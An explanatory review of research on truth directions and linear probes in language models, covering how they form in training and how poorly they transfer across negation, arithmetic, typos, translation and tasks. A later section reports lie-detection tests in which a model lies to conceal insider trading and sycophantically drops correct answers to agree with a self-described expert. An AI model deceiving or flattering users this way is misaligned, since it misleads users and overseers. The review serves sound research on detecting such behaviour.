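None of the five tasks used to find the evaluator involves judging whether a statement about the world is true. The closest is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which a model can do by comparing the two. The evaluator may therefore be a general mechanism for judging text, with no special connection to facts.

The steering experiment supports this. Steering along a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences also raised ratings of logical consistency, and in Qwen2.5-7B it raised ratings of chatbot responses to almost 5. Good grammar, sound inference and a helpful answer have little in common except that all three deserve a high rating. The words closest to the evaluator's activity include "confirm", "verify" and "identical". These would fit a check for truth, a check for matching or simple approval, so they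 don't show which one the evaluator performs.

On CREAK, at least Qwen2.5-7B and the two Gemma models judged factual claims about as well without the components that Feldhus and colleagues removed. If these models have a circuit for judging facts, those components are probably not an essential part of it. A truth detector built from the evaluator might therefore give a well-written falsehood a high score, but Feldhus and colleagues did not test this with true and false statements of equal quality.

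## How a truth direction can form during training

Models learn to separate true statements from false ones during training, even though they are trained to predict the next token and nobody labels their training text as true or false. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes on statements about animals in Llama-3.1-8B. Every probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained weights, but only 0.50–0.58 with random weights. The circuits described so far don't explain why training produces this separation.

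Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that models learn to separate truth from falsehood because true statements tend to appear together in text, as do false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first error can therefore better predict what comes next.

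### Why reliability helps prediction

Suppose each training text names two countries, each followed by a capital city, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". In 80% of the texts, both capitals are right. In the other 20%, both are random picks from a list of 100 capitals. After reading "France Paris Japan" or "France Rome Japan", the model has to predict the next word.

A model's loss on a word is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to that word. If the model ignores the first statement, its best option is to give "Tokyo" a probability of 80.2% and each of the other 99 capitals 0.2%. If it can tell which kind of text it is reading, it can give "Tokyo" 100% in reliable texts and every capital 1% in unreliable ones. The average losses, in bits, are:

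| Model | Reliable texts (80%) | Unreliable texts (20%) | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the first statement | 0.32 | 8.88 | 2.03 |
| Can tell the texts apart | 0 | 6.64 | 1.33 |

Telling the texts apart saves 0.70 bits per prediction, so training favours a model that does it. If ρ is the share of reliable texts and there are very many possible answers, the saving approaches

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

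This is largest, at 1 bit, when half the texts are reliable. When 99% are reliable, as in most of the experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues, it is only 0.08 bits.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is too weak to support this argument. Ravfogel and colleagues used about 71,000 event labels from 2,913 articles. The chance that two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" was 0.09%, about twice what you would expect if the labels were independent. But these labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. In "The company did not sign the deal", the signing counts as false, although the sentence may be true. The result may therefore partly reflect clustering of negated sentences.

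The idea builds on *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, in which Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggested that truthful sources share features such as a formal style, and that models learn to recognise this "persona". In one test, they trained small models on arithmetic from four invented speakers. Probes predicted the truthfulness of an answer more easily when the same speakers were reliable across all operations than when each speaker was reliable on different operations. Ravfogel and colleagues removed style and named speakers from their data, so their models could detect unreliable text only by checking the statement itself.

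### A one-layer model

To see how a model might do this check, Ravfogel and colleagues built a model with a single attention head and no MLP. Its input is a subject, an attribute and a second subject, such as "France Paris Japan", and each word has its own direction in the residual stream. The head gives equal attention to every word so far. At each position, the model computes

output = N(current word + position + average of W(word + position) over the words so far)

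W is a matrix that the model learns, and N is normalisation, which divides a vector by its length.

Write in(word) for the direction that marks a word as input, and out(word) for the direction that raises its logit. Leaving out the position terms, training gives W roughly this form:

W(France) = −a₁ in(France) + b₁ out(Paris)

W(Paris) = a₂ in(France) − b₂ out(Paris)

All four coefficients are positive. The term b₁ out(Paris) is the memorised fact, because it makes "France" promote "Paris". The matrix does the opposite for "Paris", so the two contributions tend to cancel. For "France Rome", W(Rome) contains Italy and Rome instead, and nothing cancels:

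W(France) + W(Rome) = −a₁ in(France) + a₂ in(Italy) + b₁ out(Paris) − b₂ out(Rome)

The squared length of this sum is 2a₁a₂ + 2b₁b₂ greater than that of the true statement's vector, so a false statement produces a longer vector than a true one.

Normalisation turns this difference in length into something a linear probe can read. Here is the calculation at the second word with all four coefficients set to 1:

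| | "France Paris" | "France Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the averaged W terms | 0 | 1 |
| Squared length with the current word and position added | 2 | 3 |
| Position component before normalisation | 1 | 1 |
| Position component after normalisation | 1/√2 = 0.71 | 1/√3 = 0.58 |

The position component is the same in both cases before normalisation, which shrinks it more when the vector is longer. A probe that reads only this component, with a threshold of 0.65, would classify both statements correctly.

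Without normalisation, no linear probe could separate all the true statements from the false ones. The vectors for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Any linear score therefore gives the two true statements the same total as the two false ones, so the true statements can't both score above a threshold while the false ones both score below it.

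The same cancellation also adjusts the model's confidence. After "France Paris Japan", the terms for France and Paris largely cancel, so "Tokyo" has clearly the highest logit. After "France Rome Japan", the leftover term for Paris gives "Paris" the same logit as "Tokyo", and normalisation shrinks both. The model becomes less certain, as it should when the text is unreliable.

### Memorising first, separating truth later

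This check can work only once W contains the memorised facts, so memorisation should come first. Ravfogel and colleagues found this order when they trained a similar one-layer model with learned attention and learned word vectors. The model had 512 subjects to memorise, and 99% of its training texts were reliable.

The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps. At that point it predicted the memorised attribute almost every time, even after a false statement. The truth signal appeared abruptly around 7,500 steps, after the model had seen about a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability in false texts. As in the simpler model, probes could separate true from false only after normalisation.

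The signal appeared later when fewer texts were false, but it still appeared when only one in 1,000 was. It never formed when all the texts were true, because the model learned to attend only to the current subject. A model with learned attention therefore seems to need some false text in training before it checks earlier statements.

Small transformers with MLPs learned in the same order when trained on pairs of sentences from CounterFact. The two sentences in each pair were about the same relation, such as where people work, and were either both true or both false. The models memorised the facts quickly, then developed a truth signal and became less certain after false sentences.

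Ravfogel and colleagues studied how a model first acquires a general way of judging statements. The models in Davidson and colleagues' study had already finished pretraining, so they probably had this ability and needed only a partial memory of a new fact to use it. That would explain why they could judge an invented cure before they could name it, the reverse of the order above.

### Evidence from pretrained models

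Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for signs of this process in larger models. They gave Llama 3 8B sentences about the languages people speak. The correct answer in the third sentence was about 4.6 times less likely when the first two sentences were false than when they were true. This fits the idea that models use the truth of earlier statements to adjust how much they rely on memorised answers, but it doesn't show that they use the same mechanism as the one-layer model.

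The best evidence on the order of learning comes from training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B. At each snapshot, the researchers measured how often the model completed facts correctly, how much less certain it was after false sentences than after true ones, and how well a probe could tell true contexts from false ones.

| Training step | Facts completed | Added uncertainty after false context (entropy) | Probe AUROC |
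|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The two phases are much less distinct here. Memorisation rises fastest at first, but the truth signal grows alongside it, long before memorisation levels off. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because the model keeps meeting new facts throughout training. That is plausible, but the table would look similar if both simply improved with training.

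Progress may also be less steady than these snapshots suggest. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested snapshots of the open models OLMo 3 and Apertus. In one test, the models saw correctly labelled examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, then had to judge surprising truths and common misconceptions. OLMo 3 repeatedly switched between judging what was true and judging what sounded true, while its scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable. These tests measured answers, so a truth signal may have been present even when the model didn't use it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found that post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, reorganises how models represent truth.

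Large models probably don't rely on the one-layer model's exact mechanism. In Pythia-6.9B, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and they found no evidence that normalisation creates it. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, gave six models of 1 to 13 billion parameters right and wrong one-word answers to 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport. Right and wrong answers moved the internal vector in different directions but about equally far from its position before the answer, with average differences of at most 5.5%. The one-layer model depends on a difference in length, which this result doesn't support. The result is not a direct test, though, because Marín measured how far the vector moved rather than its total length.

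### A signal built from memory

In the one-layer model, a statement counts as true if it matches what the model has memorised. If the model had learned "Australia Sydney" in training, then "Sydney" would cancel and "Canberra" would not, and the probe would classify the false statement as true. A signal built this way can't correct a false association, because the model computes the signal from that association.

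Such a detector could still catch an answer that departs from the model's memory, for instance because false text earlier in the prompt misled the model. When Ravfogel and colleagues added a truth direction to Llama 3 8B's activations in layer 11, the right answer tended to become more likely, even after false sentences. This could work only for facts the model had memorised correctly.

If truth signals in larger models also depend on memory, they should be weaker for facts the model doesn't know. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A single direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.94 on 45 pairs about well-known facts that the model could complete. The AUROC was 0.79 on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset where the model could complete only 32% of a sample of prompts. However, CounterFact also covers more varied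 relations, which are harder for one direction to fit. Comparing known and unknown facts of the same kind would be a better test.

What a model memorises depends on what its training data contains most often or most predictably. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right solution 59% of its combined probability for the right solution and all possible wrong ones. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would give it 50%. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent rule, the preference for right solutions disappeared in nearly all tests. When the false rule produced 80% of the solutions, the model preferred the wrong solution in 90% of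 pairs.

Krestnikov measured which solutions models prefer and did not measure their internal truth signals. But the results suggest that a model could memorise a widespread, consistent misconception as easily as a fact. Ravfogel and colleagues avoided this problem by making false attributes random, so the most frequent attribute was always the true one. Real falsehoods are rarely random, and many people repeat the same ones.

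### A true sentence or a reliable text

The training data in these experiments also makes the signal hard to interpret. The two statements in each text were either both true or both false, so "this sentence is true" and "this text is reliable" always had the same label. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe's task was explicitly to classify the surrounding context.

The signal's position suggests that it concerns the text as a whole. In the one-layer model with learned attention, probes reached an AUROC of about 0.9 at the second subject, where the model has to either use or discount its memorised answer. They reached only about 0.6 at the first attribute, where the false statement is complete. The three-layer model usually computed the signal at the first attribute and then copied it forward, so a signal about one sentence can become a signal about the whole text.

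Probe scores on pretrained models also depend on context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Putting an unrelated sentence, or even random characters, before a sentence often changed its score, which should not happen if the probes tracked only the sentence's truth.

A single reliability signal for the whole text doesn't fit all the evidence either. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B replayed conversations in which an AI claimed to be conscious or to have spiritual powers. A direction that had separated factual from false answers then ranked false answers higher on questions about those topics, but it still separated them correctly on basic science questions. The direction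 may track what the current speaker would say about a topic, which matches the truth only when the speaker is reliable on that topic.

In real text, a writer may be right about France's capital and currency but wrong about its president. The one-layer model can't represent such differences, because it learns one relation and gives each subject a single attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one way a truth direction can form, probably among several. They trained on one relation at a time and left open whether a signal learned from one relation would work on another.

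## How far truth directions generalise

Researchers test whether a truth direction learned from one relation works on others by fitting a probe to one set of statements and applying it unchanged to a different set. If the direction represents truth, it should work whatever the topic or wording.

### A direction fitted to simple statements

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark ran such tests on Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built most of their datasets from fixed templates, with statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other datasets added "not" to these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or". They also removed some obvious hints. For example, each country appeared about as often in false statements about cities as in true ones, so the word "China" did not indicate whether a statement was true.

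Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide which activations to probe. They asked Llama-2-13B whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". As expected, the model's answer changed when they patched the city's name or the end of the prompt. It also changed when they patched the end of the statement. They therefore took their activations from the statement's full stop, where the model has processed the whole statement.

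Their probe requires only two averages. If μ⁺ is the average vector of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones, the truth direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

and the probability that a statement is true is

p(x) = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the statement's vector minus the average of the dataset, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and true statements average (3, 5) while false ones average (1, 5). The direction θ is then (2, 0), so the second number has no effect on the result. For a statement at (3.5, 9), subtracting the overall average of (2, 5) gives x = (1.5, 4). Then θ · x = 3, which σ turns into a probability of 95%.

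Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds the best boundary between the two groups instead. If another feature, such as the topic, partly overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts the direction away from that feature. This helps on statements like those in the training set, but the tilted direction may differ from the one that represents truth. Marks and Tegmark make a similar correction, using σ(θ · Σ⁻¹x), only when they test a probe on more statements from its own dataset. Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction within the true and false groups.

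In the two larger models, the directions transferred well between very different topics. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish words, whichever training method Marks and Tegmark used. As a control, they trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text that made no factual claim. These probes did well on the Spanish words, where true statements are also the probable ones, but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are improbable. The truth probes must therefore have relied on more than the probability of the text.

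Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect the model's verdicts. They added a direction to the activations at the end of false statements about Spanish words and asked the model for "TRUE" or "FALSE". In Llama-2-13B, adding a difference-of-means direction computed from affirmative and negated statements about cities moved the verdict 85% of the way to the verdict for true statements. Subtracting it from the activations for true statements moved the verdict 97% of the way to the verdict for false ones. A logistic regression direction from the same data moved the verdicts only 33% and 52% of the way, though it classified statements about as accurately.

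This is good evidence that the model uses something along the direction. However, a direction derived from the likely and unlikely texts also moved the verdicts by 70% and 54%, despite being a poor truth detector. Where truth and probability nearly coincide, changing the verdict doesn't show which one a direction represents. The datasets also contain only simple, uncontroversial facts, so results on them can't show whether a direction represents what is true or what most people believe.

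### What the wording gives away

A probe could also succeed by learning a pattern in the words. To measure what a probe could achieve from wording alone, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on short sequences of letters and words from the same statements, without a language model.

These classifiers did little better than guessing on most of the datasets, but they were right 97–99% of the time on the comparisons of numbers. All the numbers lie between fifty-one and ninety-nine, so a statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is almost always true. A probe's score of 99% on other statements from the same dataset is therefore almost no evidence that it detects truth.

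Transfer tests are more informative because a pattern in the wording of one dataset rarely helps on another. The table compares Garg's classifiers with Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes. The figures are accuracies, and guessing would score 0.50.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
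| Cities, with and without "not" | Spanish words, with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Cities, with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The top two rows are strong evidence for a direction more general than any pattern of words. Garg measures this by how much of the possible improvement over wording a probe achieves. In the top row, this share is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%.

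In the bottom row, the classifier has learned that a statement is true if it begins with a large number, which is wrong for every "smaller than" statement in the test. The probe on Llama-2-13B fails in almost the same way, and the one on Llama-2-70B is barely more accurate than guessing. The same kind of probe can transfer from arithmetic to Spanish but fail when a single word changes from "larger" to "smaller".

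The difference is in the training data, which includes statements and their opposites in the top two rows but only one kind in the bottom two. Larger models don't reliably solve the problem, since a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities did worse on negated ones in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one.

### Negation and the two directions

A probe that responds to the match between a city and its country will get "Paris is in France" right and "Paris is not in France" wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that earlier truth probes could fail on negated statements.

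Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain these failures with two directions. Along the general direction, true statements are on one side and false ones on the other, with or without "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction, affirmative statements separate in the same way, but negated ones separate in reverse. Leaving out the topic and other features, the vector of a statement is

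x = τg + τpa

where g is the general direction and a the polarity-sensitive one. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements finds 2(g + a), because p is always +1. If g and a are perpendicular, this probe gives a negated statement the score

2(g + a) · τ(g − a) = 2τ(|g|² − |a|²)

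The outcome depends on which direction is stronger:

| Length of g | Length of a | Score of a true negated statement | Score of a false one | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −16 | +16 | Ranks them backwards |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Can't separate them |
| 3 | 1 | +16 | −16 | Ranks them correctly |

If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the polarity-sensitive part cancels and the probe finds 2g. This explains why Marks and Tegmark's probes improved when they added negated statements about cities, even though those statements contained no new facts.

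Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. *Truth is Universal* reports that their detector based on these directions classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. But they studied only one layer in each model, and the balance between the directions changes from layer to layer.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* followed this change through all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. These early probes seem to respond to whether the city and country belong together and ignore the negation. The word "not" alone can't explain the result,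 because all the negated statements contained it, so a probe that only detected "not" would have scored 0.5.

At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one. The probes began to rank negated statements correctly in the middle layers. The two directions therefore appear to be equally strong only at one stage of the model's processing of a sentence. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change in Llama-2-13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

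An early-layer detector is therefore especially risky, because it would look perfect on an ordinary test of affirmative statements. The middle layers pass the negation test, but only for one template about cities, in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

### Arithmetic and counting

The same study varied how much work a model has to do before it can judge a statement. Probes on facts about cities worked from early layers, while probes on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" worked only from much later layers. Similarly, correct sums appeared late in the small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied. A layer that works well for probing facts may therefore work poorly for arithmetic.

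A probe trained on single arithmetic operations transferred better to an easy task on a different topic than to harder arithmetic. At layer 25, it reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities. It did much worse on arithmetic with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and worse still on expressions with three. Even a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

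Counting gave a similar result. Probes were almost perfect on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". The model can judge this one without counting, by checking that both cities are in France. On five-city statements, a probe trained on statements of the same length reached an AUROC of only about 0.82, and one trained on two-city statements scored 0.57. Most of the drop occurred when the list grew from two cities to three.

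These failures may have more to do with the models than with the directions. If Llama-3.1-8B can't count the French cities in a list, there is no correct verdict for a probe to detect. The researchers argue that this inability can't explain the poor transfer to longer lists, because a probe trained on those lists could partly separate true statements from false ones. But the separation was incomplete, with an AUROC of 0.82, so the model may still have judged many statements wrongly. The study did not compare the probes with the model's own answers. Longer lists also make the sentences longer, which could have affected the probes.

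### Asking the model to judge

The truth direction also changes when a prompt asks the model to judge a statement. The researchers compared a bare statement with the same statement placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions from the two prompts were almost perpendicular in many layers, and a probe trained on bare statements failed on the questions in some layers. Differently worded questions gave very similar directions.

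The full change seems to require both the question and the cue to answer. When the researchers kept the question but removed "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. When they kept the cue but replaced the question with an unrelated sentence, the direction moved, though less far. At "Answer:", the model is about to answer, so a probe there may partly detect the coming "yes" or "no" instead of an assessment the model makes whether or not it is asked. The study can't settle this because it did not examine what the models went on to write.

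Asking for a verdict helped some probes transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of the single-operation probe on statements about cities rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the two-operation probe improved from weak transfer to 0.96. In the Gemma models, mainly the probes trained on counting improved. No version of the question made probes reliable on the longer lists.

### Typos, translation and word order

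All of these tests apply a probe trained on other statements to new ones. If the probe fails, the true and false ones may still separate well along another direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, avoided this problem by training new probes each time they altered the text. A fall in AUROC then means that true and false statements have become harder for that kind of probe to separate along any direction.

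They tested ten models of 1 to 70 billion parameters from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and changed the word order to imitate Yoda, the *Star Wars* character, as in "Much to learn, you still have". To measure how unfamiliar each version was to a model, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

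Less expected text has a higher perplexity. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For OLMo, whose training data are public, statements with higher perplexity contained phrases that were rarer in those data.

In Llama-3.1-8B, all probes started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on a set of simple true and false statements. Adding typos, changing the punctuation or using Yoda's word order lowered the AUROC roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. This happened in most models and on four datasets. Larger models were not clearly more robust, as the AUROC fell fastest in Llama-3.1-70B and hardly at all in Gemma-3-4B.

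Haller and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge in a brittle form, tied to the wording they saw in training. A less drastic explanation is that the models can't parse the altered text. A few typos can split "Sevastopol" into unfamiliar tokens, and the early MLPs may then fail to retrieve facts about the city that they still store.

The results for typos and word order fit both explanations. The translation results fit brittle knowledge better, because translation damaged the separation between true and false statements more than the other changes did while leaving perplexity about the same. The similar perplexity suggests that the translated sentences were not strange to the model. But equal perplexity may not mean equal familiarity, because perplexity is an average per token and models split words differently in different languages. The translations also came from a machine translation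 system, and a mistranslated name can make a true statement false.

Haller and colleagues also repeated the test on exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly. The probes' performance declined at least as fast on these as on the full set, so the problem isn't limited to facts the model never knew. But answering the original questions correctly doesn't show that the model could have understood the versions with typos.

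In a third kind of test, Haller and colleagues asked the model whether each statement was true and compared the probabilities of the two answers. This measure declined even faster than the probes did, which makes it unlikely that the probes simply missed a signal the model was still using.

Negation had no effect on Haller and colleagues' non-linear probes after retraining. The models evidently still separate true from false negated statements, and the earlier failures came from applying a direction fitted to other sentences. The result also shows that a change in meaning can leave probes unaffected when the words stay familiar.

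Much of the damage from heavy typos probably comes from the model failing to parse the text, while the damage from translation may be partly due to brittle knowledge. A cleaner test would be to ask the model to rewrite each altered statement in standard English. If it could do that but still couldn't tell true from false, the knowledge itself would be brittle. Either way, a detector's accuracy on clean English doesn't carry over to messy or translated text.

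### Directions for different tasks

A detector for a model's mistakes has to work on the model's own answers, where transfer is worse. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether answers from three models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were correct. They used seven datasets of trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics problems.

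Probes transferred between TriviaQA and two other sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed elsewhere. The biology and mathematics probes transferred especially poorly. Azizian and colleagues compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen-2.5-7B, most pairs of directions had a similarity below 0.5, while the pair from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, between which probes transferred well, was above 0.7.

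They describe the directions as nearly orthogonal (perpendicular), which is a loose description of similarities as high as 0.5. The vectors have 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. A similarity of 0.4 would therefore mean that two directions have a substantial part in common, though too little for a probe to rely on.

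*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) later found lower similarities on other tasks. In five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the similarity between directions for correct answers on science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions never exceeded 0.31, and most values were within 0.17 of zero.

Azizian and colleagues also trained probes on six datasets together and tested them on the seventh. These probes scored well below one trained on the seventh dataset itself. Even the best weighted sum of the six separate directions, chosen using examples from the seventh dataset, scored lower than that probe. The seventh dataset's direction must therefore lie partly outside the span of the other six.

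This doesn't necessarily mean that models have seven notions of truth. A probe on a model's own answers can succeed by recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong, without assessing the answer. What makes a question hard differs between biology and algebra, so such probes would point in different directions even if the model judged all statements the same way.

### General and specific directions

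*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, offers a way to reconcile these results. It proposes that models contain some truth directions that work across many domains, some that work across a few and some that work in only one. A probe trained on a single domain finds a mixture of these, so its failure in other domains doesn't prove that no general direction exists.

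Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and five types of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as the inference from "A implies B" and "B implies C" to "A implies C"
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, such as whether an action is wrong

Probes trained on any one of these types transferred well to the others. They also transferred to some tests in which the model lies to reach a goal, for example by concealing insider trading.

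They failed on two other kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the sycophancy test, the model first answered a science or mathematics question on its own. A user who claimed expertise then asked the same question and suggested an answer. The model was counted as lying if it abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. The researchers paired each lie with an honest case in which the user suggested the model's original answer, so the model agreed with the user in both.

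A probe trained on the sycophancy data could tell the cases apart with an AUROC above 0.95, so missing information probably doesn't explain why the other probes failed here. They may have failed partly because the questions are much harder than statements about triangles. Testing them on right and wrong answers without a user's opinion would show how much of the failure comes from sycophancy.

The probes also failed the expectation-inverted test, in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers counted true statements as lies because they broke that instruction, so a detector of literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 and a detector of obedience to the prompt would have one near 1. The probes scored 0.55, which means that they detected neither and had largely lost the ability to tell true statements from false ones after an instruction to lie.

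When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it performed about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They take this as evidence of a general direction. But to succeed on the expectation-inverted test, the joint probe has to score a true statement as honest after a neutral prompt and as dishonest after the instruction to lie, so it can't be tracking only whether the statement is true.

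A joint probe can also succeed without any shared feature. Suppose truth in one domain changes only the first number in a vector, and truth in another changes only the second. The direction (1, 1) then separates true from false statements in both domains. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may combine separate features in this way. This could also explain why steering along a general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for right answers, while steering along most of the specific directions increased it.

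You would expect combinations of this kind to produce the failure that Azizian and colleagues found on a left-out dataset. The results on the five truth types are better evidence for a shared feature, because a probe trained on definitions could not have learned a separate rule for fiction.

Ying and colleagues also separated the directions by fitting one to all domains, erasing it from the activations, fitting another to what remained, and repeating this several times. The first direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% on insider trading. They then removed further directions shared by smaller groups of domains. Probes trained on what was left still worked well in their own domain but were close to chance in most others. The activations therefore hold truth information in several directions, and a detector that relies on one direction uses only some of it.

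### A better measure of similarity

Two probes can point in quite different directions and still classify statements in nearly the same way. Each activation vector in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, but the activations in these tests vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions. Differences between the probes along the thousands of other directions lower their ordinary cosine similarity but have almost no effect on their scores.

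Ying and colleagues therefore weight each direction by how much the test data vary along it. For two probes with weights a and b, the similarity is

(a · Σb) / √((a · Σa)(b · Σb))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Take a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first number and 1 along the second, the weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83.

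Across pairs of domains, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Ying and colleagues suggest that the low similarities Azizian and colleagues reported partly reflect a poor measure. They may be right about the similarities, but the probes in that study also failed direct tests, which don't depend on how similarity is measured.

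The near-perfect fit is not very surprising, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If one probe separates those statements almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with the first probe's will usually separate them too. The measure helps explain why transfer succeeds or fails, but it requires a probe trained on the new domain, which someone facing a new kind of falsehood does not have.

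### The effect of post-training

Post-training makes it harder for truth probes to transfer to sycophantic lies. In the pretrained versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the assistant versions, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59. The direction for sycophancy also became less similar to the directions for the other four types.

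Ying and colleagues think this might help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than pretrained models, but the experiment shows only that the two changes occur together. The result also depends on the method: in the Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. Still, a detector that transfers well in a pretrained model needs a new test after post-training, particularly if it is meant to detect sycophancy.

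### Sentences about the probe itself

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe can be right about every sentence. One counterexample is "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE". A score of "false" would make the sentence true and a score of "true" would make it false, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski and applies to any probe, linear or not. It rules out a perfect detector for all of English, but only because of sentences that refer to the detector's own output. It doesn't limit how accurate a probe can be about cities, medicine or arithmetic.

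## When a detector reads recall instead of truth

A detector trained on a model's own answers may learn to recognise how the model arrived at an answer instead of whether the answer is true. Recall and truth usually coincide, because a model tends to be right about subjects on which it has stored many facts and has to guess when it has stored none. But a strong association can also lead the model to recall a wrong answer.

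Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which often appear together in text. A model could use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct. (Obama taught law in Chicago but studied elsewhere, so "taught" would work better here.) The same association could lead the model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although the right answer is Honolulu. If the model produces both answers in the same way, its activations may not show which one is wrong.

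### Three kinds of answer

Cheang and colleagues divided the answers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B into three groups:

- Factual associations are correct answers.
- Associated hallucinations are wrong answers that depend strongly on the subject, such as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace.
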